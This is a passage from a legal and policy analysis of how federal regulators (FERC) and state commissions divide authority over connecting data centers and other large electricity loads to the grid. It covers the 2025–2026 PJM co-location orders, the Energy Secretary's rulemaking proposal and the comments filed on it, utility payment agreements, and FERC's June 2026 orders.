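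FERC put these duties on the generator and on the eligible customer. A generator's owner must name an eligible customer to take transmission service for the data center. If an existing plant switches to serving a data center, its owner must pay the full cost of any upgrades needed to keep the grid reliable, and the plant cannot begin serving the data center until the upgrades are in service. An owner who does not want to name an eligible customer can disconnect from PJM and supply the data center in isolation, as the National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) notes. FERC's leverage therefore came from the plant's use of the interstate grid.

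The order also changed PJM's rules for behind-the-meter generation, which supplies a customer without using the grid. PJM had let a utility subtract any amount of that generation from the customer's demand when calculating transmission charges. FERC found that this could shift costs to other customers and leave PJM unprepared if a large on-site generator failed. It required a limit on the amount subtracted, with a three-year transition and protection for certain existing contracts.

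### Where FERC drew the jurisdictional boundary

FERC claimed exclusive authority over a generator's connection to the interstate grid and over the interstate transmission service that an eligible customer uses to serve a data center. It held that putting a data center behind the generator's connection does not remove FERC's authority over that connection. It cited *Tennessee Power*, Order No. 2003 and the 2006 PG&E order in support, but wrote only that it had exercised jurisdiction over "certain interconnections" to the transmission system.

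The states kept authority over retail rates, including how a utility divides its federally approved transmission costs among its retail customers. They also decide who may sell electricity at retail, which power plants to build, and which plants may serve co-located load.

FERC declined to resolve "comprehensively" who has jurisdiction over connecting the retail customer, because it could decide the case without doing so. This is the most important limit on the order as a precedent. An ordinary data center has no neighboring generator whose connection FERC can regulate, so only the order's reasoning about transmission service applies to it. That reasoning is still a substantial precedent, because the utility serving an ordinary data center is usually a transmission customer too.

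PJM's *Summary of December 18 Co-Located Load Order* (2026) described the result as "regulatory overlap" rather than a gap. This seems accurate for co-location, since FERC and the states each regulate part of the arrangement. Vistra's complaint about ordinary load remained unresolved, because FERC still had not said whether the connection itself was a federal matter.

### What changed on rehearing

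Several parties asked FERC to reconsider its decision, a step called rehearing that comes before going to court. Meanwhile, PJM began filing the required tariff changes. In April 2026, FERC accepted PJM's procedures for new generators serving co-located load but rejected its changes to the definition of co-located load, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Further Compliance Filing in PJM Co-Location Proceedings* (2026).

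FERC answered the rehearing requests on June 18, 2026, the same day it issued the six show cause orders. Its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) left the jurisdictional reasoning largely intact.

Constellation wanted FERC to confirm its authority over a generator's sale to a retail supplier that then resells the power to a data center. FERC agreed that the first sale is wholesale and under exclusive federal authority, but repeated that states decide which plants may serve the data center. FERC did not explain how to reconcile these positions if a state forbids a particular plant to serve data centers through any supplier. Such a rule might be a legitimate choice about generation, or it might amount to blocking a wholesale sale.

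Constellation also warned that states could use their power over retail costs to undermine the new services. Some utilities had asked state commissions to let them refuse retail service unless a data center signed a payment guarantee based on its full demand. FERC treated the terms of those guarantees as outside the case and did not narrow its statement that states control retail cost allocation. But it repeated that eligible customers must be able to choose the new services, and that states may not intrude on federal wholesale rates, even to pursue legitimate goals.

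A group of industrial customers argued that the behind-the-meter rules regulated activity on the customer's side of the retail meter, since on-site power need not use the transmission system. FERC replied that it was regulating how PJM calculates a transmission charge, which is plainly a federal matter, and not the generation or its delivery. This answer seems convincing, and it could apply to an ordinary data center with its own generators. FERC can decide how much of the data center's demand counts toward the utility's transmission bill, while the state decides which retail customers pay that bill.

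Exelon and FirstEnergy raised the hardest objection, arguing that states should decide when a utility may cut off a retail customer and what backup power it must provide. They also pointed out that the demand response program in *EPSA* had let states bar their retail customers from participating. FERC rejected the argument about backup service mainly because the companies had not identified any part of the December order that set retail terms. It also said the law had not required a state opt-out even for demand response, citing a 2020 decision that FERC alone decides who may participate in wholesale markets. The analogy is imperfect because a data center buying power from a utility is not participating in a wholesale market. A more specific challenge might therefore have a better chance, especially if a state requires full backup service for a customer whose utility has reserved only interruptible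 transmission.

FERC did reverse part of its earlier decision by extending the new services to customers with behind-the-meter generation, reasoning that they too might be willing to limit what they take from the grid. This brings the precedent closer to the ordinary case, because a data center with its own turbines can be a normal retail customer of its local utility. Under the netting limit that FERC accepted, a utility can generally subtract no more than 50 MW of load at one location when its network charges are calculated. If a data center used 300 MW and generated all of it on site, its utility would still pay network charges on 250 MW unless it chose one of the new services. FERC exempted certain factories that use both the heat and the power from an on-site plant, as long as their demand stops when the plant does.

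Customers using the new services need equipment that limits their withdrawals. They lose access to those services the second time they fail to obey an instruction or operate the equipment properly. PJM proposed to start offering the services in June 2029. FERC urged it to consider an earlier date, and PJM had to file further changes by August 17, 2026.

FERC also left unresolved whether to charge data centers that use little or no transmission service but may still depend on the grid. Commissioner Judy Chang worried that these data centers might leave others to pay for it, according to Troutman Energy Report. She supported waiting for experience with the new services before adding a charge.

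### Southwest Power Pool's large load rules

FERC's approvals for the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) involve facts closer to those of an ordinary data center. In January 2026, FERC accepted SPP's process for studying "high impact large loads" and a way to assess new generation meant to serve them. In June, it accepted a conditional transmission service for such loads, under which customers accept possible interruptions. In its order to PJM, FERC praised these as "innovative and proactive steps".

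The SPP rules cover large loads whether or not they sit beside a power plant. They suggest that FERC thinks a federal tariff can properly govern how a large retail customer's effect on the regional grid is studied. They are therefore better evidence than Order No. 2003 of how a grid operator might handle an ordinary data center.

However, SPP proposed these changes itself under section 205. FERC had to decide whether SPP's proposal was just and reasonable, a test that several designs might have passed. It did not have to find, under section 206, that a tariff without such a process was unlawful. The approvals therefore show that a grid operator may adopt these rules, but they are much weaker support for the claim that every operator must adopt them.

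### Payment agreements between utilities and data centers

The earlier decision with the most similar facts may be *Order Accepting Transmission Security Agreement* (2026), in which FERC accepted a contract between Commonwealth Edison (ComEd) and Aligned, the developer of a data center campus in Coal City, Illinois. The campus will not share a connection with a power plant. Aligned will be a retail customer under ComEd's state tariff and will not itself take transmission service from PJM. ComEd still filed the contract with FERC because its terms "may be construed as affecting" federal transmission rates.

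The agreement protects ComEd's other customers if ComEd builds for a data center that arrives late, uses less power than expected or never opens. Each year, ComEd compares the transmission revenue from Aligned's load with a guaranteed minimum, which is 80% of what a supplier would pay to serve 80% of the scheduled load. If charges rise in proportion to demand, this comes to about 64% of the revenue expected from the full load. Aligned pays any shortfall, up to a cap. It must also provide a bank guarantee, and it must pay a fee if it ends the contract early. ComEd committed to credit these payments against the transmission costs it recovers from all customers.

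FERC did not examine whether those terms were adequate. It applied the *Mobile-Sierra* presumption, named after two Supreme Court cases, that a freely negotiated contract between sophisticated parties is just and reasonable unless it seriously harms the public interest. FERC also stressed that its decision did not prejudge any generally applicable rules, and that the Illinois commission could still set the terms of retail service, including additional consumer protections.

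Chang agreed with the result but doubted that it protected other customers. In her simplified example, a 600 MW data center guarantees payment for 450 MW. Other customers' rates would rise if the data center used no more than the guaranteed amount and serving it required more than roughly $200 million of upgrades. She also noted that customers may pay for a transmission line over 40 years, while these guarantees last perhaps 8 to 10 years.

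This risk is real because ComEd agreed in the contract to support spreading the upgrade costs across its general transmission rates. Chairman Swett and Commissioner David LaCerte defended that approach in a separate statement. They explained that FERC's pricing policy lets a utility charge either an average rate that includes the cost of the expansion or a rate based on that cost alone, but not both.

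Utility Dive reported that FERC accepted five similar ComEd agreements with other developers. It also reported that the Illinois attorney general's office had objected to proposed ComEd agreements because nothing guaranteed that the promised revenue would cover the cost of the new facilities. In 2025, FERC had accepted a comparable agreement between PECO, a Pennsylvania utility, and Amazon. According to Utility Dive, FERC refused the market monitor's request to consider the data center's effect on generating capacity and energy costs because it thought the issue was outside the scope of the case. *Commissioner Chang's Concurrence* notes that such agreements can affect both federal transmission rates and the traditional relationship between a utility and its retail customers.

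These cases show that FERC will review a contract with an ordinary retail data center when the contract affects transmission revenue, but not that FERC could require every utility to sign one. ComEd and Aligned both wanted the agreement, and FERC did not discuss whether it could have imposed the same terms. If a federal rule made the guarantee mandatory, FERC could no longer cite the parties' consent when a state objected.

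The distinction may become harder to maintain because ComEd has asked the Illinois commission to make signing such an agreement a condition of retail service. Chang pointed out that future agreements would then no longer be purely voluntary, so FERC might have to reconsider whether they deserve the *Mobile-Sierra* presumption. But the state would be compelling customers to sign, which would not establish that FERC has the same power.

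### When a voluntary proposal goes too far

A utility's consent cannot give FERC authority that Congress withheld. In 2025, Tri-State, a cooperative that supplies power to local utilities in the West, proposed its own terms for very large customers. The terms would have applied to Tri-State's dealings with its member utilities, but FERC rejected them that October because Tri-State had not shown that they avoided regulating the customers' retail service, Utility Dive reported.

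Tri-State (2026) announced on August 14, 2026 that FERC had approved its high-impact load tariff, on the condition that Tri-State clarify how it would handle certain agreements with members on the eastern grid. A wholesale supplier's tariff can therefore include terms about large retail customers, but FERC looks at whether those terms govern the supplier's wholesale dealings or the customer's retail service, even when the supplier wrote them.

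## The Energy Secretary's 2025 proposal and the objections to it

FERC rejected Tri-State's first set of terms on October 27, 2025. The same day, it invited comments on Energy Secretary Chris Wright's proposal that FERC write national rules for connecting ordinary retail customers to the transmission system. FERC had never decided whether such connections are themselves a federal matter, but Wright thought they were.

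### The Secretary's power to propose a rule

Section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977 lets the Energy Secretary propose rules and policy statements on any function within FERC's jurisdiction. The U.S. Code's *Initiation of rulemaking procedures before Commission* gives FERC "exclusive jurisdiction" over the proposal and requires it to take final action within any reasonable time limit the Secretary sets. The section does not require FERC to adopt the proposal. Nick Guidi, an attorney at the Southern Environmental Law Center, told Utility Dive that he also believed FERC had to respond but did not have to adopt the rules.

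The section covers only functions that FERC already has, so Wright could not enlarge FERC's authority by proposing a rule. His view that FERC had jurisdiction carried no special legal weight either. After *Loper Bright*, a court reviewing the rule would decide that question for itself.

FERC also had some freedom over the deadline. The section requires any time limit to be reasonable and specifies no penalty for missing one. For rules that set electricity rates, it also requires full consideration of the issues and a chance for interested people to give their views. Wright allowed a little over six months, which left little time for the detailed proposed rule and second round of comments that normally follow an advance notice.

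Guidi called the move "quite unusual", but it was not Wright's first that year. The Department of Energy also lists an August 2025 proposal on FERC's policy for approving gas pipelines, and one on hydroelectric permits that Wright sent the same day as the large-load proposal.

### What the proposal would have required

The Department of Energy defined a large load as one above 20 MW, the threshold FERC uses for large generators. It asked whether a different threshold would be better, or whether FERC needed one. The rules would have covered new loads of that size connecting directly to transmission facilities, including what the department called "hybrid facilities", where a load and a generator share a connection.

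The department listed fourteen principles, many of them adapted from FERC's rules for connecting power plants. A developer would pay a deposit for engineering studies, show that its project was ready, and pay a penalty if it withdrew. The department hoped this would discourage speculative projects and so improve forecasts of demand. Engineers would study new loads and new power plants together where practicable, because putting a data center near a new plant can reduce the need for new lines. Customers that agreed to cut their power use on request would get faster studies, possibly within 60 days.

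The department gave the example of a hybrid facility with a 500 MW load beside a 600 MW power plant. The owner might request the right to send 100 MW to the grid but no right to draw power from it. Engineers would study the site on that basis, and the owner would have to install equipment to keep the site within those limits.

The large load would pay for all the network upgrades that the studies assigned to it, though the department asked whether the load should recover some of the money over time through credits. The load could also choose to build some of the facilities itself. The utility serving the load would pay for transmission based on how much power the load had a right to withdraw.

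The proposal placed duties on both the utility and its customer. Charging a utility for transmission is ordinary federal regulation, but requiring a data center to pay deposits, penalties and upgrade costs would apply FERC's rules directly to a retail customer, which explains much of the states' opposition.

### The argument that connection is part of transmission

Wright claimed in his covering letter that connecting large loads directly to interstate transmission "falls squarely within the Commission's jurisdiction". The proposal itself gave four justifications, each a short paragraph.

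The department's first argument relied on FERC's decisions about power plants. In Order No. 2003, FERC had called interconnection a "critical component" of open access transmission service, and the department thought the same was true of connecting a large load. This argument rests on the broader reading of those decisions, in which FERC's authority does not depend on the plant's wholesale sales.

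The other three justifications follow the Supreme Court's reasoning in *EPSA*. The department argued that connecting a large load is a practice that directly affects wholesale rates, that regulating the connection does not regulate the retail sale, and that denying FERC jurisdiction would conflict with the core purposes of the Federal Power Act. It did not explain how the connection itself, rather than the demand that follows, affects wholesale rates. The omission is serious because *EPSA* did not let FERC regulate every retail decision that affects a wholesale price.

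To support its point about the Act's purposes, the department asserted that any large load connecting to the transmission system does so to obtain transmission service. The Organization of PJM States (OPSI), which represents the state commissions in PJM's territory, disagreed. It argued in *Initial Comments of the Organization of PJM States, Inc* (2025) that customers connect to buy power at retail, and that the utility, not the customer, seeks transmission service.

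The department's description fits a data center on unbundled service and OPSI's fits one on bundled service, but the department did not distinguish between the two kinds of service. It quoted Justice Thomas's opinion in *New York v. FERC* that Congress gave FERC jurisdiction over all interstate transmission "without qualification", a view only three justices held. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOE Invokes Rare Authority to Direct FERC to Accelerate Grid Access* suggested that this quotation might foreshadow the controversy to come.

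A footnote in the proposal created another difficulty by listing "open and non-discriminatory access to capacity, energy, and ancillary services" among the benefits of transmission service. If the department meant that a data center should be able to buy from other sellers, it was describing retail competition, which FERC cannot order. The department probably did not mean that, since it disclaimed any control over retail sales, but it did not explain the phrase.

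### Support for a federal role

FERC extended the deadline for initial comments by a week, to November 21, 2025, and received roughly 175. According to JD Supra's *Federal–State Jurisdictional Issues Raised by Data Centers and Large Load Interconnections*, large customers and power plant developers generally supported quick action and wanted faster, more predictable connections.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reasoned from Order No. 2003 that FERC had already established its authority over interconnection to the transmission system. SEIA (2025), the solar industry's trade association, urged FERC to standardize the procedures and agreements for new large loads, including loads near new power plants. It worried that data centers were growing much faster than the generation needed to serve them, and that forecasts of their demand were inaccurate.

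Other supporters of reform described specific problems. Vistra complained that PJM had no defined process for connecting load, and that its tariff and manuals gave too little detail about how to study it. Constellation and others objected that the studies overlooked what was already known about how a customer would operate, including its willingness to cut its use. FERC cited these filings in June, along with Microsoft's comments on study timelines and delays. Such complaints cannot establish jurisdiction over the physical connection, but they can help show that a practice FERC already regulates, such as studying whether the grid can provide transmission service, is not working well.

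Some of the companies with the most to gain were cautious. Meta recommended guidance, best practices and, where appropriate, minimum standards, because it feared a detailed national rule would slow utilities that were already connecting data centers efficiently. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, asked for "a measured approach" that respected the historic balance between federal and state roles. Equinix, which operates data centers, took no position on who had jurisdiction but wanted governments to coordinate. Talen Energy, which owns power plants, warned that litigation between FERC and the states would delay new generation.

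These four statements appear in *Reply Comments of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners*. The association represents state commissions and had an interest in selecting these statements. None of them denies that FERC has authority over these connections. They are better evidence that the industry feared delay than that it agreed with the states about the law.

Some consumer advocates, policy groups and regulators accepted part of the federal case:

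- The Joint Consumer Advocates, who represented residential customers in Pennsylvania and Delaware, supported federal regulation of the transmission and wholesale aspects of connecting large loads. They wanted states to keep their existing authority, including over connections to distribution lines.
- The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (2025) opposed federal jurisdiction over ordinary loads but saw more room for discussion about hybrid facilities. Power can flow both ways at such a site, and FERC already regulates how generators connect to the transmission system.
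- PJM (2025) thought a federal connection process deserved further exploration. It asked FERC to begin with guidance on matters that were clearly within its wholesale and transmission authority.
- The R Street Institute (2025), a think tank that supports competition in electricity, did not question FERC's authority over loads linked directly to the transmission system. It objected to using that authority as broadly as Wright proposed.

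### Objections to any federal role

Nineteen state commissions, including those of Virginia, Maryland, Kansas, Georgia, California and Pennsylvania, filed their own comments. According to NARUC, all of them were concerned that federal jurisdiction over load connections would or could intrude on state authority over retail rates and service. Thirteen members of OPSI also endorsed its joint comments. Ohio's commission abstained from that vote but filed separately.

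*Initial Comments of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners* (2025) made the broadest argument, that connecting a retail customer is part of retail service. The association cited the Federal Power Act's exclusion of retail sales and the prohibition in section 212(h). It also argued that Congress passed the Act to fill a narrow gap in state power and left everything else to the states. The Supreme Court had rejected much the same historical argument from New York in 2002.

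NARUC's objection about rates was stronger. When a state commission sets retail rates, it divides a utility's costs among households, businesses and industry. If FERC took over part of the service to one group, the state commission would have to account for terms it had not chosen, and the other groups' bills could change.

The department replied that the proposal did not regulate retail sales. That seems right for the price of energy, but it is less convincing for deposits, penalties and upgrade payments, which a state might also impose as conditions of retail service. The Pennsylvania commission pointed out that FERC had recently taken a strict view of a similar boundary in *Tri-State*, where it held that it could not regulate retail rates "no matter how direct, or dramatic" the effect on wholesale rates. But *Tri-State* concerned terms for retail service, and FERC could fairly treat a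 rule about the interstate transmission system differently.

The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission also raised the local distribution objection, arguing that the "last mile" to a customer always includes some local distribution, however high the voltage. It thought such facilities met every part of FERC's seven-factor test except reduced voltage, and that the size of data centers had made voltage a less reliable guide to what counts as local distribution. It also quoted FERC's statement in Order No. 888 that states have jurisdiction over "the service of delivering energy to end users" even where no distribution facilities can be identified.

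Wright had tried to avoid this objection by limiting the proposal to direct connections to facilities that the seven-factor test classifies as transmission. If Pennsylvania was right about the last mile, the rule would then cover almost nothing. The Joint Consumer Advocates asked FERC to define "directly". The passage from Order No. 888 is harder to answer because it concerns the service as well as the equipment. FERC would have to argue that studying and reinforcing the shared network is separate from delivering energy to the customer. That distinction is plausible for a new line 50 miles away, but much less so for the wire that runs into the data center.

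Pennsylvania also objected under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject an environmental rule based on shifting power generation to other sources. Pennsylvania argued that Congress had never clearly authorized FERC to regulate the connection of loads.

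FERC could reply that Congress expressly gave it authority over interstate transmission, and that the Supreme Court upheld a major restructuring of the industry on that basis in *New York v. FERC*. This reply works only if connecting a retail customer counts as transmission, which is in dispute. FERC's long history of leaving these connections to others would also help the states, because the Court in *West Virginia* considered the history of the power the agency claimed.

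OPSI questioned whether there was a problem for FERC to solve. A large new customer brings a utility more sales and more opportunities to invest, so OPSI saw no motive to discriminate. It also noted that the department had offered no evidence of discrimination.

I find no direct answer to that last point in the proposal, which simply cited the growth in demand.

The better reply to OPSI is that section 206 also covers rates and practices that are unjust or unreasonable for reasons other than discrimination. A confusing or slow study process could be unjust or unreasonable even if utilities treated every customer alike. OPSI's argument is also weaker where the company that owns the lines will not make the retail sale, because that company has less to gain from a new customer.

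### Objections to the breadth of the proposal

Other commenters could have accepted some federal rules but thought these covered too much. Some objected that the 20 MW threshold was too low. OPSI reported that states in PJM's region had adopted or were considering thresholds of 25 to 100 MW. Pennsylvania's commission had issued a tentative model tariff for customers of at least 50 MW, or 100 MW across several sites. It warned that a 20 MW rule would disrupt the process for connecting ordinary industrial customers, which had worked well for decades. The department had invited comments on other thresholds, so FERC could have raised the threshold without giving up the rest of the proposal.

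The Georgia commission and Duke Energy wanted any rule to apply only to participants in regional grid operators, according to NARUC. In Georgia and much of Duke's territory, the local utility still owns the power plants and plans generation, transmission and retail service together. Power for Tomorrow, a group that defends this traditional model, argued in *PFT to FERC* that such utilities were already adding large customers without harming reliability, and that data centers were choosing their states. The Energy Department could answer that FERC had applied Order No. 2003 nationwide, although that rule was meant to help competing generators.

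The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, said it raised its jurisdictional concerns to help FERC produce a durable final rule. It thought FERC could make meaningful reforms "without wading into the most sensitive jurisdictional issues". The Large Public Power Council, which represents large publicly owned utilities, considered FERC's jurisdiction over the terms of these connections "far from clear" and feared that FERC would end up controlling the transmission part of bundled retail rates.

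The disagreement over siting was narrower. The department disclaimed control over where companies build power plants but did not do the same for transmission lines. Under Pennsylvania law, landowners can contest a high-voltage line before the state commission approves it. OPSI therefore insisted that a customer's option to build its own facilities remain subject to state siting and permits. FERC's rules for generators already include an option to build, so a sentence preserving state permits would probably have resolved the disagreement.

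The utility's duty to serve was a harder issue, because connecting data centers faster does not add the power needed to fulfill that duty. OPSI warned that if data centers connected before new power plants were ready, PJM's capacity market could only produce high prices until generation caught up. OPSI asked FERC to clarify who would be responsible for ensuring there was enough generation.

The proposal partly addressed this by favoring customers that agreed to cut their electricity use and by studying loads together with generators. OPSI agreed that joint studies might encourage data centers to bring their own power. But the department did not address whether a utility could delay a connection because it lacked generation. A utility might then have had a federal obligation to connect one customer and a state obligation to protect the supply of the others.

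### State tariffs already in force

By November 2025, at least 20 states had approved or were considering special tariffs or similar measures for large loads, according to NARUC. In a letter to FERC the following April, NARUC (2026) argued that these measures were already protecting other customers and that new federal rules might undo them. Its examples included:

| State and utility | Approved | Main terms |
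|---|---|---|
| Ohio, AEP Ohio | July 2025 | Contracts of at least 8 to 12 years, exit fees, and a minimum demand charge of 85% for the largest data centers |
| Louisiana, Entergy | August 2025 | A 15-year contract under which the customer pays up front for transmission and guarantees the annual cost of new power plants |
| Virginia, Dominion | November 2025 | Contracts of at least 14 years, collateral, and minimum charges based on contracted capacity |
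| Michigan, Consumers Energy | November 2025 | Minimum billing of at least 80%, exit fees, and collateral based on the time left in the contract |

Georgia's commission requires utilities to file a contract at least 30 days before signing it if the customer might use more than 100 MW. In March 2026, the Illinois commission approved deposits that protect ComEd's other customers if a data center abandons its project after ComEd has begun planning or ordering equipment.

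The strongest evidence for the states' position comes from Ohio. NARUC reported that AEP Ohio's forecast of new load fell from about 30,000 MW to 5,600 MW through the tariff process, which removed projects that were unlikely to go ahead. Wright wanted national deposits and penalties to remove such projects, but Ohio had done so through retail regulation.

NARUC concluded that there was "no regulatory gap" in assigning transmission costs to large customers, although it acknowledged that state commissions might need more detailed information from grid operators. Its argument is persuasive for costs within one state, but Virginia's commission cannot reduce the share of a regional line's cost that PJM assigns to customers in Ohio.

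Federal charges could also interfere with state ones. NARUC gave the example of a data center that had paid for network upgrades through a federal process and was therefore exempt from other retail transmission costs. Virginia might then have to recover those costs from other customers. FERC could avoid this by coordinating its credits with the states' retail rates, but the department had not explained how the two would work together.

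The Harvard Electricity Law Initiative (2026), an independent group at Harvard Law School, focused on pricing rather than jurisdiction. In response to a filing by WIRES, a transmission industry group, it offered four other ways to charge for large loads, all of which it considered compatible with FERC's existing policies. In one, the data center would pay for upgrades and receive credits against the standard transmission rate. In another, it would pay for upgrades in return for interconnection rights and still pay the standard rate for using the network.

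NARUC cited the WIRES filing to show that federal control of connections could raise costs for other retail customers. The Harvard group, in *Comments submitted in FERC proceedings by the Electricity Law Initiative*, described it as an example of how spreading upgrade costs across all customers harms consumers. The group argued that FERC's 1994 transmission pricing policy does not protect them. Because that policy governs federal transmission rates, the group's argument supports federal action on who pays, but it does not depend on Wright's claim that FERC can regulate the connection itself.

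The states and Wright disagreed about jurisdiction but were closer on cost. NARUC told FERC that if it went ahead with a rule, large customers should pay 100% of their upgrade costs, which was also Wright's position. Consumer advocates worried that the proposal was too vague to guarantee this. NASUCA (2025), their national association, called the proposal an "unprecedented extension" of federal jurisdiction over retail loads and said the missing details would determine whether ordinary customers were protected.

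### FERC's response in April 2026

NARUC had asked FERC to hold a two-day technical conference with state regulators and other commenters in January 2026 before proposing a rule. OPSI suggested other forms of cooperation that the Federal Power Act allows, including joint hearings and boards of federal and state members. It also noted that FERC's demand response rule had let states keep their retail customers from participating.

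On April 16, FERC postponed its decision until June. It agreed with Wright that large loads created an urgent need for reform, and it listed the actions it had taken while his proposal was pending. These included rejecting Tri-State's filing for exceeding FERC's jurisdiction and one from Duke Energy Carolinas for failing to allocate costs reasonably. FERC also repeated Wright's invitation to utilities to propose their own changes under section 205.

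FERC promised that its June action would be "quick, efficient, and legally durable", but did not say whether it accepted Wright's view of its jurisdiction. Many commenters had warned that Wright's theory would lead to years of litigation. In June, FERC relied on a narrower theory, based on its authority over transmission service to the utilities that serve large loads.

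## The legal reasoning of the June 2026 orders

In its order to PJM, FERC explained its authority in three passages, on studies of whether the grid can serve a large load, the cost of the resulting upgrades, and connections for power plants that serve large loads nearby. FERC stated firmly that it has authority over the studies. Its conclusions about PJM's tariff were preliminary, so PJM could still persuade it that the tariff was lawful.

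### Studying whether the grid can serve a data center

FERC started from its duty under the Federal Power Act to keep transmission rates just and reasonable, along with any practice that directly affects them. It cited *New York v. FERC* for its authority over unbundled retail transmission, and its own earlier rulings for the point that some connections are part of transmission service. It then reasoned as follows:

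1. The utility serving a data center needs transmission service, and FERC has exclusive authority over the rates and terms of that service.
2. Before providing the service, the grid operator or the owner of the lines must study whether the system can carry the extra power.
3. The study determines which network upgrades the system needs.
4. The cost of those upgrades goes into transmission rates, so the study directly affects the rates.

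FERC concluded that it can require a tariff to explain clearly how these studies work.

This reasoning combines two arguments. The first is that the study is an "essential component" of providing transmission service, so FERC can regulate it as part of that service without showing any effect on rates. The second is that the study directly affects rates, which is the test from *EPSA*. The first argument seems stronger. A developer's choice of where to build a data center also affects transmission rates, because it determines which upgrades the grid needs, but FERC plainly cannot regulate that choice. The study is different because the transmission provider carries it out in order to provide transmission.

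FERC's past practice also supports its authority over studies. PJM's tariff already provides for studies when an eligible customer requests new transmission service. The customer must pay the full cost of the minimum upgrades that the grid would not otherwise have needed, less any benefits the upgrades bring. FERC also compared the studies to regional transmission planning. It regulates that planning under Order No. 1000, a 2011 rule, because planning determines which lines utilities build and so affects rates. Consistency with past practice matters more after *Loper Bright*, so FERC can defend its authority over studies more easily than it could have defended Wright's claim over connections.

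But PJM's existing study rules don't cover many data centers. Most utilities already take network service, and when one of them adds a data center, it notifies PJM and amends its service agreement. The owner of the local lines does much of the study by its own methods. FERC acknowledged that the owner's studies may determine both whether a large load can connect and what upgrades it requires. A single study can therefore decide both a matter over which FERC claims authority and one over which it does not. A state could fairly argue that FERC is in effect regulating the retail connection, and FERC's answer will depend partly on how carefully the new tariff language separates the two matters.

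### How FERC avoided claiming the retail connection

Wright's proposal would have made the data center itself pay deposits, penalties and upgrade costs. FERC instead proposed to regulate transmission service to eligible customers "on behalf of" large loads. FERC can therefore impose duties on the data center's utility or other supplier without claiming authority over the data center or its physical connection. Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* described the orders as among FERC's most explicit statements so far on the division between federal and state authority for large loads.

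FERC interpreted the phrase "on behalf of" broadly. It covers a new request for transmission service, a new or modified delivery point, and a utility on network service that simply includes a large load in the growth it reports. A data center that takes unbundled service is itself an eligible customer, and FERC can impose the duties on it directly. *New York v. FERC* supports that result.

Across the three passages, FERC recognized five areas that remain with the states. The table pairs each with the closest matter FERC claimed for itself.

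| Left to the states | Closest federal matter |
|---|---|
| Terms of retail sales to large loads | Terms on which the utility buys transmission |
| Which companies may sell electricity at retail | Duties of the company that takes transmission service |
| Siting and construction for the large load's project | Studies of the upgrades that the transmission system needs |
| Resource planning and the mix of power plants | Terms on which a power plant connects to the transmission system |
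| How retail customers share transmission costs | Preventing cost shifts among transmission customers |

FERC did not list the physical connection of a retail customer under either federal or state authority. A state could argue that it is part of retail service or of the project's construction, but FERC did not say so. It wrote that it "need not comprehensively address" its jurisdiction over other aspects of adding large loads "at this time". A later commission could therefore still adopt Wright's theory. A court reviewing these orders would have little reason to rule on that theory, since FERC did not rely on it.

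### The terms FERC proposed

FERC preliminarily found that PJM's tariff should define large loads as a separate category. Its suggested thresholds of 50 MW and 69 kV would apply to a single site behind "one or more points of interconnection", so a developer could not avoid the rules by giving a large campus several smaller connections. In response to Wright's 20 MW threshold, New Mexico's state commission and the Nebraska Power Review Board recommended 50 MW, while the Michigan utility DTE and the transmission company ITC suggested between 50 and 100 MW.

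The definition resembles one that FERC had accepted from SPP, but SPP's also covers loads of 10 MW or more that connect at 69 kV or below. FERC left those loads out of its suggestion to PJM without giving a reason. The omission keeps the rules further from local distribution, where *Detroit Edison* protects state authority. FERC's authority over interstate transmission doesn't depend on the size of the load, so the 50 MW threshold has no such legal significance. It only identifies customers large enough to need special treatment.

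FERC then asked PJM to explain how its tariff could remain lawful without terms such as these:

- **Applications:** PJM would accept them at any time, charge a non-refundable fee, and require stronger evidence that the project is ready at each stage. The utility would have to disclose similar requests for the same data center.
- **Studies:** They would take no more than 60 to 90 days and would account for a data center's willingness to cut its use. Engineers would consider alternatives to new lines, such as better conductors or devices that redirect power, and would explain any decision not to use them.
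- **Operation:** The transmission customer would provide hourly forecasts and live data. PJM would be able to disconnect the load remotely, and the tariff would specify how quickly its demand may change.
- **Contracts:** Standard provisions in the transmission service agreement would make the operating requirements enforceable.

SPP's rules, for example, require a $10,000 application fee and a $100,000 deposit for the main study. Large loads may not change their demand by more than 20 MW per minute unless SPP directs otherwise, so a 300 MW data center would take at least 15 minutes to go from idle to full power. FERC did not prescribe these figures for PJM.

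FERC also asked whether PJM should offer flexible data centers the same three services it had created for co-located load. FERC wanted any changes to apply prospectively, with enough time for companies to finish nearly complete agreements.

### Keeping costs from shifting to other customers

The second passage on jurisdiction concerns the risk that other transmission customers will pay for upgrades if a data center uses less power than expected or never opens. FERC reasoned that it has a duty to address this risk because upgrade costs are inputs to rates it regulates. Many commenters also worried about household bills, but FERC replied that its authority extends only to transmission rates.

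Some of the best support for a federal role came from a state regulator. The Kansas Corporation Commission told FERC that its rate plan protects retail customers by requiring large loads to make minimum payments toward transmission. But Kansas could not protect them against the cost of regional lines planned for data centers that are never built. Buckeye, the Ohio cooperative, likewise argued that a utility's retail tariff protects its own customers but not other companies that buy transmission. These comments are hard to reconcile with NARUC's claim that there is no regulatory gap.

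FERC's proposed remedy is a standard cost recovery agreement between PJM, the owner of the lines and the eligible customer. If the data center falls short of its plans, the eligible customer would still make a minimum payment toward the owner's revenue requirement, the amount the owner may recover each year through transmission rates. FERC suggested basing the minimum on the megawatts of service requested and securing it with a form of credit. To avoid duplication, the eligible customer could rely on security the data center had already posted under a retail agreement. The owner would credit the payments against the costs it recovers from transmission customers. FERC asked for other ideas and did not propose changing how PJM divides the cost of regional lines.

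The agreement would protect some customers better than others. The eligible customer is often the data center's own utility, which may also own the lines. If the data center fails, that utility owes the minimum payment, and its state commission decides which retail customers cover it. A neighboring cooperative would be safer than households served by the same utility. Commissioner David Rosner wrote in his concurrence that these agreements keep stranded costs from shifting to residential customers, but they can do so only if states make the data center pay.

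FERC also proposed that PJM publish searchable data on the amount of new large load in each zone, the local upgrades planned to serve it, and their estimated cost. At a meeting of federal and state regulators in February 2026, the chair of Iowa's commission had said that states need such data because they cannot assign a transmission cost to the responsible customer without knowing what caused it. The proposal poses little threat to state authority because it leaves state commissions to decide how to use the data.

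### Power plants that serve nearby data centers

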